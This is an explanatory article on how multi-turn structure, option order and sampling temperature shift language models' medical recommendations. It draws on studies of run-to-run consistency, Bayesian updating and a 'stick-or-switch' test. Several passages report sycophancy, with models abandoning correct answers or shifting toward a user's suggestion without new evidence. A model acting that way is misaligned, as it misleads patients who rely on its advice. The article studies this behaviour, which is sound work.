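# How the structure of a conversation changes a language model's medical recommendations

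## How a chat model answers a medical question over several turns

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. A chat model is a large language model set up to reply to a user's messages, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people ask chatbots medical questions. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 22% said they use them for information about treatments (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

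Patients rarely present a whole case at once. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes people who work through a health concern in fragments, by trial and error, over several exchanges. The same model can make different recommendations for the same patient depending on whether the user names the possible treatments together or one by one, which treatment comes first, and when the user provides the facts. A change in the recommendation is a structure effect if the clinical information stays the same and the change is larger than the model's ordinary variation from one run to the next.

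A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is one conversation with its own history, and a fresh session starts with none. The user can present the whole case, the question and all the options in one message (a single-turn presentation) or over several turns (a sequential presentation).

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The random pick is called sampling. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer, which they sample in the same way.

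A setting called temperature controls how much the pick favours the leading token. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a reply so far reads "I would restart the drug" and there are only three possible next tokens: "now" with a score of 2, "soon" with 1 and "later" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.7, the probability of "now" rises to 77%. At 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

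A single token can change the rest of a reply. Once the model has written "later", it computes every following token from a text that contains that word, so the rest of the reply will probably give reasons for waiting. Two people who paste the same question into new sessions can therefore get different advice. Researchers have measured this run-to-run variation for medical questions too.

Experimenters choose the temperature according to what they want to know. Guo and colleagues kept the default settings, 0.7 for the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and 1.0 for OpenAI's GPT models, because ordinary users get those. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, set it to 0 for all fourteen models they tested. A temperature of 0 removes most of the variation, although small numerical differences between runs on shared servers can still change the answer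 when two options are almost equally likely. It also hides how strongly a model favours its answer. A model that favours restarting the drug by 51 to 49 gives the same answer at 0 as one that favours it by 99 to 1, but rearranging the conversation would presumably change the first model's answer much more easily.

### What the model receives at each turn

The model's parameters do not change while a user chats with it, so information about the patient carries over from one turn to the next only as text. When the user sends a second message, the software passes the model the first message, the model's first reply and the new message, usually preceded by standing instructions from the developer. At the third turn, it passes all of this again, along with the model's second reply and the user's third message. The earlier messages and replies are called the conversation history.

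When a model writes its tenth reply in a conversation, its input contains ten user messages and its own nine earlier replies. If each message is 20 words long and each reply is 200, the model wrote 1,800 of those 2,000 words. If the user had put the same facts into a single message, the input would be 200 words, all written by the user. In the longer input, the facts are spread among provisional answers, caveats and perhaps a recommendation that the model made before it had half of them. The probabilities for the next token depend on the whole input, so there is no reason to expect them to be identical in the two cases. Only an experiment can show how much they differ and whether the difference is enough to change a recommendation.

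Some chat products shorten a long history, and some add material from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can create memories from a user's health conversations to personalise later chats and, with permission, can draw on connected medical records. A new chat is a completely fresh session only when such features are off. Most researchers avoid this problem by sending their questions to the model directly through a programming interface.

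### An illustration: restarting an anticoagulant

The following case illustrates how two conversations can differ. It is not medical advice.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that makes a stroke close to five times as likely. Clots form mainly in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch in the heart, and can travel to the brain. Anticoagulants lower the risk of clots but raise the risk of bleeding. When a patient bleeds from the stomach or bowel, doctors often stop the drug, and someone then has to decide whether and when to restart it.

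The evidence is stronger on whether to restart the anticoagulant than on when. *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* (Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies with 68,611 patients. In the two largest cohorts, patients who restarted had 44% to 66% fewer clotting events such as strokes, and neither pooled analysis found a significant rise in repeat bleeding. None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, and doctors may well leave the sickest patients off the drug, which would make restarting look better than it is. The intervals before restarting ranged from under seven days to several months, and too few studies compared early with late restarts to identify the best time. According to the review, the 2023 US guideline makes no recommendation on timing.

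So a reasonable doctor could defend any of three courses:

- **Restart now.** Once the bleeding is under control, patients at high risk of clots generally benefit from an early restart, according to *Managing bleeds on anticoagulant therapy*, a guide for clinicians. The *Practical guide on left atrial appendage closure for the non-implanting physician* cites a meta-analysis that links a restart within two weeks to fewer clots and deaths, though the comparison there is with patients who did not restart at all.
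- **Restart later.** Waiting gives the lining of the gut time to heal. It has more appeal for a patient with poor kidney function, which raises the risk of another bleed.
- **Use another treatment.** A cardiologist can close off the appendage with a device. *Clinical Outcomes and Postprocedural Antithrombotic Management After Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion* describes this as an established alternative for selected patients who cannot take anticoagulants long-term or tolerate them poorly.

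Now imagine two conversations with a chat model. Both open with the same words:

> "A 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation was taking apixaban when she bled from a stomach ulcer five days ago. Her doctors treated the ulcer through an endoscope and stopped the apixaban. She has high blood pressure and mildly reduced kidney function. Her blood count has been steady for three days."

In the first conversation, the message continues: "The options are to restart apixaban now, to restart it in four weeks, or to close the left atrial appendage instead. Which of the three do you recommend?" The model replies, and the conversation ends.

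In the second, the opening message continues: "One option is to restart apixaban now. Do you recommend it?" After the model replies, the user writes: "Another option is to restart it in four weeks. Which do you recommend?" After the second reply, the user sends a last message: "A third option is to close the left atrial appendage instead. Which of the three do you recommend?"

| | Options named together | Options named in turn |
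|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | The same | The same |
| Options known at the last reply | Three | Three |
| Options known at the first reply | Three | One |
| Recommendations the model gives | One | Three |
| Model's own text in the input to its last reply | None | Two earlier replies |
| Between the facts and the last question | The list of options | Two questions, two replies and the options, spread out |

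Only the last replies can be compared fairly, because by then both conversations have given the model the same patient details and the same three choices. At the first turn of the second conversation, the user asks whether one course of action is acceptable. A model can reasonably say yes and still prefer another course once it has seen all three.

Sampling also enters the second conversation in a way that it does not enter the first. Write F for the facts, A, B and C for the messages or parts of messages that bring in the three options with their questions, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the replies. In the first conversation the model samples one reply from P(R | F, A, B, C). In the second it samples

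The model samples R₁ from P(R₁ | F, A),
R₂ from P(R₂ | F, A, R₁, B), and
R₃ from P(R₃ | F, A, R₁, B, R₂, C).

The first reply, R₁, is partly random, and it becomes part of the input to every later reply. R₁ might endorse restarting now or advise caution, and the model writes R₃ from a conversation that includes that advice. Two users who type the same three messages can therefore reach the last question with different histories. Later replies may also move away from the model's earlier answer. Each new message introduces a new option, and a model prone to sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) might treat the mention of an option as a hint to choose it.

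### Exam questions and questions of judgement

Most experiments on these effects use multiple-choice questions rather than cases like the anticoagulant one. Each question has a keyed answer, which is the option its writer marked as correct, and the incorrect options are called distractors. Researchers often use the same three question sets, and Guo and colleagues built their multi-turn tests from all three.

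MedQA is a set of questions from medical licensing exams. For *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues collected 12,723 English questions from real and practice versions of the US exam and set aside 1,273 of them for testing. Each question has four options, one of them correct. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain when urinating after unprotected sex on holiday, and the question is what most likely caused it (chlamydia). Other questions are about the best treatment or the next examination.

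MedMCQA is larger, and its questions are much shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests. The average question has about 13 tokens, so an experimenter can present the answer options one at a time but has hardly any case history to spread over several turns. In a hand-sorted sample, about 22% of the answers were drug names, but questions about drugs are often about textbook facts.

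The JAMA Clinical Challenges are real cases that *JAMA* and its sister journals publish because they are difficult or unusual. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,524 of them, each with four answer options and an expert's discussion. They average about 371 words including the options, compared with 137 for MedQA questions. Some end with "What is your diagnosis?" and others with "What would you do next?", which is the closer of the two to a request for a treatment recommendation. Guo and colleagues used only cases from dermatology, ophthalmology and psychiatry.

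Current models do well on medical exam questions in their usual multiple-choice form. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded best scores of 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. When they withheld the options and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy across their fourteen models dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. The four options are themselves information, so the drop from removing them is not a structure effect. But it is a reason to be wary of using exam scores to predict how well a model will do with a patient who arrives without a list of options.

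With an answer key, researchers can score a model's answers without having a doctor read the transcript. If the model picks the correct option when it sees all four together but drops it when they come one at a time, the second answer is an error. Researchers can also remove the correct option and check whether the model abstains, meaning it declines all the remaining options, for example by answering "none of the above".

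The anticoagulant case has no agreed correct answer, so if a model recommends restarting now in one conversation and in four weeks in the other, neither answer can be marked wrong. An experimenter can still show that the recommendation changed although nothing about the patient did. Showing this convincingly requires running each conversation many times in fresh sessions, because a single pair of answers might differ by chance.

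Questions about diagnosis and treatment can both fall on either side of this distinction. An exam question about treatment also has an answer key, often because its author wrote the case so that one course is plainly best, and some diagnoses remain a matter of judgement even among specialists. I suspect that conversation structure has a larger effect when the options are close, since a small push is then enough to change which one the model recommends, but questions with an answer key are poorly suited to testing this.

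## What counts as an inconsistent recommendation

Suppose a chat model recommends restarting apixaban for the woman with the stomach ulcer, and two messages later it recommends waiting four weeks. Nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether something has gone wrong. The change might be run-to-run variation, if the model could just as well have recommended waiting from the start in another session. It might be a structure effect, if the arrangement of the conversation pushed the model towards waiting. An order effect is a structure effect caused by the order of the options or facts. Or the change might be a warranted revision, if the user mentioned new clinical information that makes waiting the better choice.

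Run-to-run variation and structure effects are patterns across many sessions. If a model recommends restarting in 60% of fresh sessions when the user names the options together, and in 35% when the user names them one at a time, the structure effect is 25 percentage points. Any one user gets a single answer, which may well be the same answer they would have got under the other arrangement.

A structure effect can improve a recommendation. For example, a follow-up question might lead a model to correct a miscalculated dose. The second answer is better, but the change is not a warranted revision because no new information about the patient justified it.

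### How often two sessions disagree by chance

Suppose a model recommends A in 60% of fresh sessions and B in 40%. Two sessions both produce A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both produce B with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They agree 52% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. In general, if the model recommends option i in a share pᵢ of sessions, the chance that two sessions disagree is

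D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

| Shares of the options | Two sessions disagree | Five sessions are not all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 90 / 10 | 18% | 41% |
| 80 / 20 | 32% | 67% |
| 60 / 40 | 48% | 91% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 94% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 66% | 98% |

If a model recommends A in one conversation and B in a rearranged version, that is weak evidence that the arrangement affected the recommendation. A model that recommends A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of arrangement, would give different recommendations in the two versions 48% of the time. If rearranging the conversation swapped those shares, the recommendations would differ 52% of the time. Detecting the swap requires running each version many times and comparing the shares.

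As the last column of the table shows, a count of whether a model ever changed its answer rises with every extra run, so it is hard to compare across studies. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both that count and the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The researchers tested clinical agents, which are programs that let a language model act on a health record, for example by ordering tests. Each agent attempted the same 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. With the model Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed at least once in 10 of the 20 tasks where the agent ordered anything, but only 29% of pairs of runs differed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the orders differed at least once in all 43 such tasks, and 78% of pairs differed. Both are small models, which the researchers compressed to run on local hardware, so the rates are weak evidence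 about the leading chatbots. But the share of disagreeing pairs is the better figure to compare across studies, because its expected value is the same whether a researcher runs a task three times or ten.

### When new information justifies a change

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far new information should move a recommendation. Let A be the claim that restarting now is the better course for this patient, B the claim that waiting is, and E the new information. Then

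odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that restarting is better than waiting. The patient's blood count then drops overnight, which is three times as likely in patients who do better by waiting as in those who do better by restarting. The odds fall to 9 to 3. Restarting still has a 75% chance of being better, so the model should keep recommending it, but with less confidence. If the drop were twelve times as likely in patients who do better by waiting, the odds would become 9 to 12, and waiting would have a 57% chance of being better. The model should reverse its recommendation only if the new information is more than nine times as likely when waiting is better as when restarting is better.

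That threshold assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful. If restarting wrongly did three times as much harm as waiting wrongly, a careful doctor would want odds of at least 3 to 1 before restarting. Information just over three times as likely under B would then be enough to change the decision. This problem mostly doesn't arise for a diagnosis, because the question is which disease is more probable.

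A model's answers in repeated sessions do not show how confident it is in each option, because it can give the option it rates most probable every time without being certain of it. To apply the Bayesian test, researchers need another estimate of the model's confidence, such as one based on the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that name each option.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) tested a language model outside medicine, comparing how far advice changed its confidence with how far it would change an ideal Bayesian observer's. Advice against the model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. As an example of an ideal update, suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time about a choice between A and B. The adviser is four times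 as likely to recommend B when B is right as when A is right, so a recommendation of B should lower odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A to 9 to 4, which still gives A a 69% chance of being right.

*BASIL* (2025) uses a similar framework to separate sycophancy from rational updating on what the user has said. Its measures do not require a known correct answer, so they would be useful for treatment choices that lack one, like the anticoagulant choice. The researchers tested several models on three tasks and found shifts towards the user's view that were not justified by the evidence.

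### Difficult cases

At the fourth turn, the patient mentions that she takes ibuprofen every day for her back. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, so a model that switches from recommending restarting now to recommending waiting may be right. To test whether the ibuprofen caused the switch, an experimenter can put all the facts, including the ibuprofen, into the opening message of a fresh session. If the model usually recommends waiting there too, the ibuprofen probably explains the switch. If it usually recommends restarting, the earlier turns or the late mention of ibuprofen contributed, and the switch is at least partly a structure effect. The comparison is evidence about the cause of the switch, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge whether the ibuprofen justifies it. If she had mentioned a vitamin D tablet instead, she would have given the model no reason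 to favour waiting, so a switch would be unwarranted even if the reply cited the tablet.

Suppose the user only writes "Are you sure?" If people ask this equally often after good and bad recommendations, the ratio in Bayes' theorem is 1, and the odds that the recommendation is right stay at 9 to 1. The same is true when the user repeats the original question word for word. Doubt is sometimes informative. A heart specialist might ask "Are you sure?" after 60% of wrong recommendations and only 20% of right ones. The question is then three times as likely when the model is wrong, which lowers the odds to 9 to 3. The recommendation should still stand, and a model usually can't know that it is talking to a heart specialist. The question is a good reason for a model to check its reasoning, but it isn't evidence about the patient.

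The definitions are hardest to apply when guidelines rate two options equally, because even a minor new fact can then justify a switch. A model that recommends each option in half of its fresh sessions makes no medical error, though two sessions will disagree 50% of the time. If naming one option first raises its share to 90%, there is an order effect, even though every answer is still defensible. This harms users because what looks like a medical preference mostly comes from the order in which they typed the options. The model could avoid this by calling the options equally good whichever came first, but a study that forces it to pick one doesn't allow that reply.

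### How much recommendations vary between fresh sessions

Two replies to the same question almost never have the same wording, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), small models reworded nearly every answer, with self-agreement rates of 0.11 to 0.26, but their answers scored 0.94 to 0.97 for similarity of meaning. High similarity is somewhat reassuring, but similar answers can still give opposite recommendations, such as "restart apixaban today" and "do not restart apixaban today."

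A more useful rule is to count two answers as inconsistent if they would lead the patient to act differently. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, applied this rule to 150 patient questions about breathing problems, many of them about how urgently to seek care. They asked three models each question twice in July 2026, in separate conversations several days apart. Physicians judged the two answers clinically consistent in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Only one, three and five pairs, respectively, contained outright contradictions. The researchers note that the companies might have changed the models or their settings between the two rounds.

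Xiao and colleagues left out questions on which their panel could not settle a reference answer. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, did the opposite. They wrote four short hospital cases for which guidelines give little direction and clinicians are known to differ:

- whether to give a blood transfusion at a borderline blood count
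- whether to restart an anticoagulant after a stomach or bowel bleed
- whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test has slightly worsened
- whether to use a short-acting anticoagulant around a procedure while the patient is off apixaban

All four cases involve a yes-or-no management decision. In March and April 2025, Landon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the medical system OpenEvidence about each case in five fresh sessions. They scored internal consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the model's most common answer.

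In the second case, which is close to the ulcer illustration, a 72-year-old woman on apixaban has had a bleeding ulcer treated and wants to go home on day two. GPT-4o, Gemini and OpenEvidence mostly recommended restarting the drug before discharge, while GPT-o1, Claude and Grok mostly recommended holding it. OpenEvidence and Claude gave the same answer all five times, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave a different answer once, and GPT-o1 and Grok each split three to two.

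Across all 24 combinations of model and case, the five answers were identical in 12, split four to one in six and split three to two in six. On average, two sessions with the same model and case disagreed 25% of the time. The lowest consistency score was 0.6, which is the minimum possible because at least three of five yes-or-no answers must agree. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is consistent, because a model with an 80/20 split gives five identical answers about a third of the time.

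Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested language models' treatment choices for 107 real cases of cancer of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas. A hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide on treatment together, had already discussed each case. The models chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation. The researchers submitted each case four times, using a new session with memory turned off each time and deleting it afterwards, so the differences between a model's answers to the same case were not a result of earlier answers in the conversation.

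| Model | Later answers that differ from the first | Pairs of sessions that agree | Fleiss' kappa | First answer matches the board | Most frequent answer matches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.737 | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.535 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.572 | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.430 | 72.9% | 69.3% |

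The last column leaves out the five to ten cases per model in which two answers tied for most frequent. Jo and colleagues classed each plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as chemotherapy. Some of the disagreements may therefore be about the order of treatments rather than whether to operate.

An average also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread over the patients, which makes a large difference to each patient. For GPT-4o, about 32% of pairs disagreed. If the model only ever chose between two options, this could mean an 80/20 split in every case, or a 50/50 split in about two thirds of the cases and the same recommendation every time in the others.

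Fleiss' kappa, in the fourth column, corrects the agreement between sessions for the agreement that would occur if the answers had nothing to do with the individual cases. Its formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs that agree. Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each answer across all cases and sessions. A model that recommends chemotherapy most of the time will often repeat that answer whatever the case, so its Pₑ is high. The published figures imply a Pₑ of about 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's answers were spread more evenly over the options, so its kappa is higher even though slightly fewer of its pairs agree.

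*Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* sets out a common convention in which a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Both models in that study had kappas between 0.72 and 0.84 on medical laboratory exam papers.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all answers are the same. If there are two categories and 95% of answers fall into one of them, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.905, so a model that agrees with itself in 90% of pairs gets a kappa slightly below zero. This happened in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*. On one measure, three runs gave identical results for 81.4% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2% with GPT-4, but the kappas were 0.138 and −0.005. Reporting kappa and raw agreement together is safer.

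Answers to factual questions vary too. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, gave four models 1,080 questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in five separate rounds. The share of questions that a model answered identically in all five depended on the type of question:

- **Single-choice:** 92.7% to 94.5%
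- **True or false:** 85.8% to 95.4%
- **Multiple-choice:** 72.1% to 84.2%

The multiple-choice questions apparently allow several correct options, so a model's answers can differ in more ways. The questions test knowledge rather than treatment choices, and requiring five identical answers is stricter than comparing answers in pairs.

Zhong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the variation probably comes from small numerical differences that remain at that setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes identifying details from medical notes, attributes such differences to the order in which processors add numbers and to cloud services that send identical requests to different hardware. Zhong and colleagues also put ten questions into each prompt, so a change in an early answer could affect later ones.

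Many studies don't measure consistency at all. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that only nine repeated identical queries. In one reviewed study, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, and in another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies used older models and covered different cancers, so their results don't show which model is more consistent in general.

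### Whether consistency is desirable

Consistency is easy to achieve and worth little by itself. In Jo and colleagues' study, the tumour board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that recommended chemotherapy for every patient would never contradict itself and would match the board 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best model's first answers did. But it would disagree with the board about every patient for whom the board chose surgery.

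Real models can also be consistently wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same incorrect option under five prompt styles for 77 of 200 MedQA questions. The more consistent of two models is not always the more accurate. On Zhong and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, Grok 4.1 Fast repeated its answers more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 (81.3% against 72.1%) but was right less often (72.1% against 82.2%).

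Newer models also repeat some errors from one session to the next. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026) asked three models to stage 105 cases of gum disease in three sessions each. Staging is a classification task rather than a treatment choice, but the stage guides treatment. For seven patients, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong stage all three times. It tended to make mistakes when two measurements pointed to different stages, apparently because it gave too much weight to the measurement that the staging rules rank second.

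Disagreement between sessions was still a useful warning. When Claude's three answers split two to one, the majority answer was wrong in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 7 of 92 when all three agreed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was wrong in 3 of 15 split cases and 1 of 90 unanimous ones. If a user asks three times and gets different answers, that is a sign that the case needs an expert. Three identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because asking again can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

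When a recommendation depends on judgement, some variation may reflect the lack of a settled answer in medicine. Doctors also disagree, and in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) they disagreed more than the models did. Across four scenarios, the median standard deviation of ratings was between 0.77 and 1.39 for physicians and between 0.40 and 0.55 for language models. A model that gives the same firm answer every time could leave users unaware that doctors disagree.

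A model's disagreement with itself is only partly comparable to disagreement between doctors. Two doctors may disagree because they have different experience or weigh the risks differently, and a patient can ask each of them why, but a model can give two different answers to the same input without any such reason. In a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Landon's team wrote that six clinicians would probably disagree about the team's cases too, but that it was more surprised to see the models disagree with themselves.

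For close decisions, describing the uncertainty consistently seems more important than always picking the same option. If a patient learns in every session that both options are reasonable and which facts would favour one over the other, little is lost when the model leans towards restarting on Monday and towards waiting on Tuesday. Landon and colleagues found that none of their six models explicitly described how uncertain the four decisions were. OpenEvidence, the most consistent of them, gave short and confident instructions.

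## Options introduced one at a time

Guo and colleagues designed their "stick-or-switch" experiment around users who raise possible diagnoses one by one. It compares a model's performance when the answer options arrive over several turns with its performance when they all arrive in one message. Most of the 17 models did worse when the options arrived over several turns, a loss the researchers call the conversation tax.

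The loss is harder to interpret than its name suggests, because some of it would occur even if the earlier turns didn't influence the later ones, and some of the largest figures may reflect a problem with the answer format.

### How the test works

The experiment starts from an ordinary multiple-choice question. The first message gives two options, the correct answer and a randomly chosen distractor. If the model picks the correct answer, the next message adds another distractor, and the model must "either stick to its previous selection or switch to the new suggestion". This continues until the model switches to a distractor or no distractors remain.

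In the MedQA question about the man with pain when urinating, the model might first choose between chlamydia and lupus. If it picks chlamydia, the user brings up tuberculosis, and if it sticks with chlamydia, the user brings up syphilis. The user never argues for the new option or adds facts about the patient, so a switch away from chlamydia isn't justified.

The score is the share of questions on which the model has chosen the target answer at every turn so far:

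C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1(ŷᵢₜ = yᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, yᵢ is the target answer to question i, and ŷᵢₜ is the model's choice at turn t. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the choice matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. The product runs over turns 1 to T, so a single wrong choice makes it 0 for that question from then on. If a model picks the correct answer to 950 of 1,000 questions at the first turn and abandons it on 50 of those at the second, C₁ is 95% and C₂ is 90%.

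*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure similar to C_T for conversations in which the user openly disagrees. That measure counts how often a model keeps its first answer, right or wrong, while C_T gives credit only for the target.

Guo and colleagues ran the procedure in three forms. In the basic form, the target is the correct answer. To test abstention, they removed the correct answer and made "none of the above" the target, so the model should reject every option the user names. The last form has only two turns. In the first, the user offers a distractor and the model should abstain. In the second, the user suggests either the correct answer, which the model should switch to, or another distractor, which it should reject.

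Fifteen of the models are open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The other two are GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (used in January 2026). Each open-weight model answered 1,200 questions from each of the three question sets, and each GPT model answered 400. The prompts contained a few worked examples. Most of the questions are about diagnosis and medical knowledge, and some are about treatment or the next step.

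### How often models kept a correct answer

Before running any sequences, Guo and colleagues gave the models isolated pairs, each containing the correct answer and one distractor. Every model was more accurate with pairs than with the full list of options on every question set. The average improvement was 33% on MedQA and 26% on each of the other two sets. Guessing explains part of the improvement, since a random pick is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

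The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers put the pairs into one conversation. By the last turn, 14 of the 17 models had fallen below their single-turn accuracy on MedQA. The count was also 14 on the JAMA cases, and it was 16 on MedMCQA. The average loss on MedQA was 16.4 percentage points, but models differed widely:

| Model | Points lost on MedQA | Points lost on JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|
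| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2 | 29.4 |

GPT-5.2's loss on MedQA was about three questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. Rerunning the test at OpenAI's default temperature would probably change more answers than that. So the newest model in the study showed little or no conversation tax on MedQA, at least while it had a correct answer to keep. Llama 3.1 70B's much larger losses were measured on 1,200 questions per set and are too big to be sampling error.

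Larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen 3 32B lost 40 to 60 points, and the only models that sometimes improved in the sequential version had fewer than 5 billion parameters. These small models may have improved because they rarely switched answers. A model that guesses at the first turn and then always keeps its answer would finish with 50%, about twice what it would get by guessing from the full list. C_T therefore reflects a model's tendency to keep its answer as well as its knowledge.

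### How much of the loss is arithmetic

Suppose a model picks the correct answer from an isolated pair 95% of the time. A question with five options has four distractors, so the model has to choose the correct answer over a distractor four times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The model's final accuracy would then be 14 points below its pairwise accuracy, even if the conversation had no influence on its choices.

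The conversation tax compares the final score with single-turn accuracy instead, where the correct answer also has to beat all four distractors, but in one choice. A simple model shows how the two should relate. Let the correct answer have the weight w and each of k distractors the weight 1, and suppose the language model picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight, as it does when it samples a single answer token. Then

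accuracy with all options at once = w / (w + k)
accuracy over k pairs in a row = (w / (w + 1))ᵏ

With more than one distractor, the second figure is always lower than the first, because (1 + 1/w)ᵏ is greater than 1 + k/w. For questions with five options, so k = 4, the loss looks like this:

| Accuracy on one pair | All five options at once | Four pairs in a row | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
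| 99% | 96.1% | 96.1% | under 0.1 |
| 95% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 69.2% | 65.6% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 6.3% | 13.8 |

GPT-5.2's small loss is therefore what we would expect from a strong model that treats every pair as a fresh question. Treating pairs this way could also explain GPT-4o's loss of 5.5 points on MedQA. But it can't produce a loss above about 14 points with five options, or 12.5 with four, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama 3.1 70B lost 17.2 points on MedQA and 29.4 on the JAMA cases, which have four options, so something in the sequential format apparently made its individual choices worse. GPT-4o's loss of 16.8 points on the JAMA cases also exceeds the limit, although with 400 questions the excess might be chance.

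This calculation keeps the weights the same from one turn to the next, but a real model's choices may not fit fixed weights, even when each pair is shown in isolation. Measuring the pairs directly would give a better baseline, but multiplying the average accuracies isn't enough, because errors tend to cluster on hard questions. For example, a model that always gets 90% of the questions right and guesses at random between the two options on the rest has a pairwise accuracy of 95%. The product for four pairs is 81%, but the model would get all four right on about 91% of questions. With a pairwise accuracy of 95%, the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap.

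This problem is known from research on tournaments, in which a language model picks the best of several candidate answers by comparing them two at a time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) cites earlier work on errors that persist when the comparisons are repeated, and notes that several language model judges can share the same errors. An experimenter could avoid assuming that errors are independent by running each of a question's pairs in a fresh session and measuring the share of questions on which the correct answer wins every comparison. If that share is 85% and the model keeps the correct answer on only 70% of questions in conversation, the 15-point difference is an effect of the conversation's structure.

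Stick-or-switch is also an unusually harsh tournament. The correct answer is always in the first pair, so it has to survive every comparison, and one mistake ends the sequence. If it could enter at any point with equal probability, a model with independent errors and 95% accuracy on each pair would finish with the correct answer on about 87% of five-option questions rather than 81%. (This leaves aside any preference for options that come early or late.)

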